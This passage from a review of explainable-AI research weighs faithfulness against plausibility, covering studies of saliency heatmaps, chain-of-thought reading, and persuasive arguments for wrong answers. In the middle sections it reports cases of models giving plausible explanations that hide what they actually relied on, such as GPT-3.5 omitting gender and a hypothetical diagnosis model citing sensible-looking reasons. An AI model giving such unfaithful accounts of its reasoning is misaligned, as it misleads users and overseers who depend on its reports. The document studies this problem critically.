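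The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. For *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate how important words seemed in shaded sentences from Wikipedia. With random shading, a strongly shaded "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly shaded neighbour outside the phrase tended to make a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, neighbours also affected the ratings, but the direction of the effect depended on different conditions. The researchers claim only to have shown that such effects exist in one common setting.

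These studies show that an accurate heatmap can leave people with slightly inaccurate beliefs. They are weaker evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's larger claim about intentions, because participants rated importance and did not say what they thought the model was trying to do.

### Missing causes

Readers may also misunderstand a highlight because it leaves out part of the explanation. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, imagine a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a bump threw it off the road. People looking for an explanation want to know how the car represented the situation (a limit of 50), what produced that representation (the sign and the debris), and what else contributed (the bump). They also compare the event with an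 alternative, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

Most explanation methods supply only some of this. Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican". The highlight shows that the word mattered, but not which meaning of the word affected the label. One reader may assume that the classifier responds to nationalities and expect a different result for "Best Indian I've ever had!" Another may think that it responds to types of food and expect a different result for "Best fish I've ever had!" Both readers are guessing, and at least one will probably be wrong about some future review.

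Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives people a picture of the model that new observations do not contradict. Readers should therefore be able to try other inputs and correct their guesses. On this view, faithfulness is useful but not necessary. The standard has the same weakness as fidelity, because a false picture can pass every test a reader happens to try. The paper presents a framework and hypothetical cases but no experiment on readers.

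### Following a model's written steps

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested the causes that people infer when they read a language model's chain-of-thought. They collected 30 examples from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school mathematics problems that both models solved. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the original. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation could not produce the differences.

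Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which had caused it. Participants had to pick the cause, and as a hint they saw how the target would begin without that sentence. The best performers earned bonuses.

On average, participants were right 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best score was 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or familiarity with reasoning texts. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct on only 40% of them (the abstract gives 42%). Ten correct answers out of 25 is not clearly better than chance, since random choices would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

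The average combines very different results for the models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. There were only about 25 questions for each model, so the gap may partly reflect which questions Levy and colleagues happened to include.

One question shows both why people failed and what the test leaves out. The problem was to find how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, was an obvious candidate. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model wrote "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target sentence.

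Deleting the restatement had no such effect, perhaps because the model could still find the 60 metres in the problem. As in other erasure tests, this does not prove the model ignored the restatement when it was there. A participant who chose the restatement may therefore have been right about where the model got the number and wrong only about which deletion would change the next sentence. The test also measured changes in that sentence, not in the final answer. In another question, deleting the crucial step changed "16 divided by 4 is 4" into a sentence that began to calculate 25% of 16 as a decimal, which is another way to get the same number.

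## Whether explanations should aim to be plausible

People misread even accurate explanations, which may be a reason to give them explanations they find natural. Some researchers accept plausibility as a goal, while others think pursuing it leads to deception. The two sides often have different readers in mind. A reader who wants to know whether an answer is right needs a good argument for it, while one who wants to know why a model gave that answer needs a faithful account of the model.

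### The case for human-like reasons

People often explain what they did by telling a story that makes it seem reasonable, although they cannot observe the processes in their own brains. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, the computer scientist Mark Riedl argued in 2019 that a machine's explanations can be valuable because they imitate this habit. They also cite a 2019 study by Upol Ehsan, Riedl and colleagues in which explanations generated after a decision increased users' trust in the system.

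Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out in the debate over attention that if an explanation only has to be plausible, people must judge it, and the existence of a different explanation does not count against it. One system might justify the label "positive" by citing a film's humour and another by citing its warmth, and both could be good justifications.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't require explanations to be true of the model. Both stories could convince a reader even if the classifier had relied on the director's name. More trust is not clearly a benefit either, since a good story could also make people trust a bad system. Rudin, whom Wiegreffe and Pinter cite for a similar definition of explainability, considered such explanations less desirable than actually understanding how a model relates inputs to outputs.

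### When the reader wants a good reason

The case for plausibility is stronger when the reader wants to understand the subject rather than the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer or computed it in a way that no person would. An accurate account of that process would not help the student learn about factorials, but "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120" would. Similarly, a clerk who checks a hospital's diagnosis codes needs to know whether the codes are right, not how the model chose them.

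Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on what the explanation is for. They want faithful explanations in medicine, finance and law, and put more weight on plausibility in education and storytelling.

But the student needs a justification that is correct, not just plausible. Suppose the model said that 0! is 0 because multiplying by zero always gives zero. A beginner might well believe this, yet 0! is 1 by definition. Whether a justification is correct depends on the mathematics, not on the model's workings or the reader's opinion. In the example of 5!, the student can check the multiplication, so a wrong justification would probably not stay convincing for long, but readers who cannot check an argument lack that protection.

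Sorting uses by field is also too coarse, because the same person may need different explanations for different purposes. A doctor may want medical evidence for a model's diagnosis and, separately, an account of what the model relied on. A teacher can use a program's worked solutions without knowing how it produced them, but needs to know how the program works before letting it mark exams.

### What the reader did not ask for

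Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer and should not count as a property of the explanation. Drawing on research into human explanations, they list reasons for explaining something, including learning, teaching, assigning blame, and justifying a decision to persuade someone. The recipient may not share the aim of persuasion. Users of a model want to understand how it reached a decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, even when it was. Once they understand the steps, they can decide for themselves whether those steps are plausible.

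Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue". When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation can expose the mistake, while one designed to persuade may hide it. They compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. The comparison matters even if the program intends nothing, because its developers can reward persuasive explanations and the reader will still be misled.

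Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind. A language model trained on medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites the white blood cell count and serotonin level, but it actually relied on irrelevant details such as the weekday of the appointment. A doctor who knew this would disregard the prediction, but the stated reasons look medically sensible. Matton and colleagues' nursing example, in which GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender, shows that this danger also exists in practice.

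A defender of plausibility could reply that odd explanations usefully warn people when to doubt a model. Jacovi and Goldberg partly agree. They list several uses of highlights, and in one of them a person trusts a prediction more or less depending on whether the highlight contains the words they expected. However, the warning works only if bad reasoning produces odd explanations, so a method designed to make every explanation look sensible would remove the warning.

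### Plausibility as a way to choose a method

The most detailed case against plausibility is *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI stands for explainable AI. To show that the criterion is common, it cites a review of 312 papers that proposed explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other 11 criteria.

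The paper assumes that the methods under comparison are already reasonably faithful, and argues that plausibility is still a bad way to choose between them. One reason is that people can understand an explanation they find implausible. Suppose a program decides whether a picture shows a bee or a flower, and answers "bee" because of features of the flower. A heat-map highlighting only the flower would puzzle people. If a caption described the highlighted features, they would understand how the program reached its answer but still think its reason was bad. A researcher who selected methods for plausibility could discard this explanation, and with it the evidence that the program is faulty.

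The paper also argues, too strongly, that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness, because plausibility compares the explanation with human reasons and faithfulness compares it with the model's. Agreement with human rationales is some evidence that a method is faithful, as Ju and colleagues argued, though this evidence weakens once researchers select methods for plausibility, as Herman warned.

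Researchers can make explanations more plausible by changing either the model or the explanation method. If they train the model to rely on the same features as people, its predictions may improve and accurate explanations of it will look more sensible. If they only choose or adjust the explanation method, the model still makes its predictions in the same way, so any gain in plausibility comes from how the explanation presents that process to the reader.

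The paper supports its argument with data from 35 neurosurgeons. Each looked at 25 brain scans, graded the tumour as high or low, and then saw a model's grade with a heat-map before making a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed.

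The paper takes this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a model's suggestion. But a doctor who already agreed with the grade might judge the heat-map more kindly, and a further analysis that adjusted for how easy each scan was does not rule this out. The paper acknowledges that a doctor who agreed with the model might have reached the same grade without it.

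Another analysis compared 16 explanation methods on a tumour-grading task. Methods whose highlights fell more within the tumour outlines drawn by people also produced more misleading explanations, which the paper defines as plausible explanations of predictions that are probably wrong. This result is almost inevitable, since a method that makes explanations look better in general will usually do so for wrong predictions too. Still, it shows that a high average plausibility score does not protect against misleading explanations.

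### Why odd explanations can be valuable

The harm to users is easier to see with some arithmetic. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* considers a person who either accepts a model's answer or ignores it and decides alone. Let a be the model's accuracy and h the person's. Suppose the person accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, and has the same accuracy on every kind of case. Their combined accuracy is then

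at + h[a(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − f)].

If the person accepts answers according to plausibility, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the answer is right, then t equals f. The formula then reduces to ta + (1 − t)h, a weighted average of the two accuracies, so the person and the model together cannot do better than whichever of them is more accurate alone.

Suppose that the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. The explanation looks odd for 5% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and the person decides alone whenever it looks odd. Out of 1,000 cases, the person accepts 760 right answers and decides 140 cases alone, getting 98 of them right. Together they get 858 right, or 86%, which is better than either would do alone. If a new method made every explanation look sensible, the person would accept every answer and accuracy would fall to 80%. If the same number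 of explanations looked odd, but regardless of whether the answer was right, accuracy would be about 79%.

The calculation is simplified. A real doctor might combine the model's opinion with her own, or reject its advice mainly in the cases she knows best. She could then be more accurate than either she or the model would be alone, even if plausibility were unrelated to whether the model was right. But the calculation still shows that average plausibility is the wrong target, because users benefit when explanations of right answers look more plausible than explanations of wrong ones.

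It is uncertain whether existing methods give more plausible explanations when their predictions are right. The paper reports that its authors' earlier work found no statistically clear difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical imaging tasks. Another of their studies found a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and prediction quality for 16 methods.

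### Faithfulness first

Several researchers take a middle position. Rizzo and colleagues consider it desirable for an explanation to be both faithful and plausible. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) requires an explanation to be faithful first, so that doctors can learn how the model works and when it fails. Doctors then judge the explanation's plausibility to verify the decision and spot possible errors.

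*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reaches a similar view. It rejects plausibility as an end in itself but accepts it as a means to other ends, such as checking a decision, detecting bias or discovering something new. It compares an explanation to a statistical test, which should help people check a hypothesis without favouring one result. Instead of trying to eliminate implausible explanations, researchers can then measure whether they coincide with errors.

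This position is the most defensible for readers who want to know about the model. It still lets a designer make a faithful explanation easier to read by shortening it, translating technical terms or adding a caption, as in the bee example, without changing the reasons it gives. However, it depends on establishing faithfulness first, and the available tests can do that only in part for most neural networks.

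### Whether good models have familiar reasons

The conflict would matter less if better models removed it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* lists two common beliefs: that plausible explanations show a model has learned features like those people use, and that they indicate better predictions. If these beliefs are right, a researcher could aim for a good model and a faithful explanation, and plausibility would follow.

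Some evidence suggests that explanations can be both plausible and faithful. Fayyaz and colleagues found that human rationales were usually the most faithful highlights for models trained for a task, and Kalyvas and colleagues found that plausibility and faithfulness both improved with model size.

But a model can be right for reasons that people would reject. Ju and colleagues' reading model could often answer correctly without the question, and Glockner and colleagues' model did well on MultiRC using sentences that people had mostly not marked. These models were probably exploiting patterns that might not exist in other data, so a supporter of plausibility could say that they were not reasoning well.

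The networks that do clock arithmetic by adding angles are a better counterexample, because their method is sound and does not depend on an accident in the data. Someone who expected ordinary addition could still find a faithful explanation of it very strange. With some mathematics they would recognise the method as valid, so the same explanation could become plausible. A faithful explanation of good reasoning can therefore seem implausible at first, especially if the model has found a method its users do not know.

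If the explanation of a right answer is implausible, the model may have used a shortcut that will fail on other inputs, like the film classifier's reliance on Lindqvist's name, or it may have found something useful. Testing the model on new cases can help distinguish the two, but only if the explanation has revealed the odd reason.

### How language models changed the dispute

Language models write fluent explanations of almost any answer, so plausibility is now easy to achieve. Agarwal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this is a result of training. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their responses. If raters reward explanations that sound coherent, developers are in effect training models to write plausible explanations, perhaps making those explanations less faithful.

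They did not test this hypothesis experimentally. Training for approval does not seem to make explanations uninformative, since the explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* helped readers predict the models' behaviour.

In their 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging language models' explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They describe a medical system that presents the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. They want people to treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, not as a faithful account of its reasoning.

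This is in tension with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The doctor can safely use an accurate summary of the evidence if she can check it, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning. Faithfulness becomes essential when someone acts on the model itself, for example by correcting it, challenging its decision or deciding whether to keep using it. The proposal to use explanations as arguments is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how well people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

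### Arguments for wrong answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions from two datasets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and chose the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. People then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share one.

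The table shows how the average ratings changed from those that other participants gave without any argument. There were 3,000 new ratings in total.

| Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, Social IQA | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, CommonsenseQA | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| Right, Social IQA | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Right, CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |

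Arguments for wrong answers made them seem more plausible, but arguments for right answers made them seem less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible", they take it to mean that the answer is no more than plausible. Without arguments, people rated right answers higher than wrong ones by an average of 1.76 points on Social IQA and 1.94 on CommonsenseQA. With an argument for each answer, the gap fell to about one point on both.

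Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured trust instead. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions, each with an answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and came with ordinary explanations. The other 30 were wrong and came with explanations deliberately made persuasive. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, the average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

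Participants who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with trust averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The way Fan and colleagues grouped the ratings partly explains the near-equality, however, because someone who noticed an error might have credited their own knowledge. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions wrong answers got slightly more trust than right ones. This supports the idea that a plausible explanation is most dangerous when the reader cannot check it. Since only the wrong answers had persuasive explanations, the study cannot show how people would respond to ordinary explanations of wrong answers.

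Palta and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against answers it had not chosen, and Fan and colleagues used explanations made to persuade. Both studies show how such arguments can affect readers, but they don't measure how often ordinary explanations mislead them. Neither fully supports the claim for which Herrewijnen and colleagues cite them, that people find models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers are wrong.

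### A comparison with no explanation

The experiment in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, comes closer to ordinary use. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. People who had finished high school each judged eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The problems were meant to be too hard for them to solve. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The last column of the table shows the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so a higher number means people were better at telling them apart.

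| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

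In the study by Palod and colleagues, people in every group given an explanation were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people given none. The model's written reasoning helped as much as arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided argument increased the acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. These figures do not support the study's conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

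The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, follows the same pattern. It was highest without an explanation (47.3%), lower with the one-sided argument (43.9%) and lowest with arguments on both sides (40.9%). Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited the other groups in the same way. The study is too small to show which form of explanation is best, because each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements and differences of up to roughly 14 points between groups could be due to chance.

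The study gives clearer evidence about what people think they have learned. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering, but for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had written afterwards. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, but people plainly preferred a different model's justification as an account of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer.

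Explanations can also help people do a task. *LLM4Trust* (2026) asked 20 volunteers 12 questions that involved assessing trustworthiness, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These averages do not show whether people also became more confident when the model was wrong.

The evidence on Herrewijnen and colleagues' idea of presenting arguments on both sides is mixed. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw such arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, though this could be due to chance. In Palta and colleagues' study, arguments on both sides reduced the lead of right answers from 1.76 points to 0.97 on Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.46 on CommonsenseQA. Those participants were judging everyday situations they already understood, so a clever argument could do little except create doubt. The exam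 problems in Palod and colleagues' study were mostly too hard for the people judging them, who had more to gain from any argument that pointed to a possible mistake.
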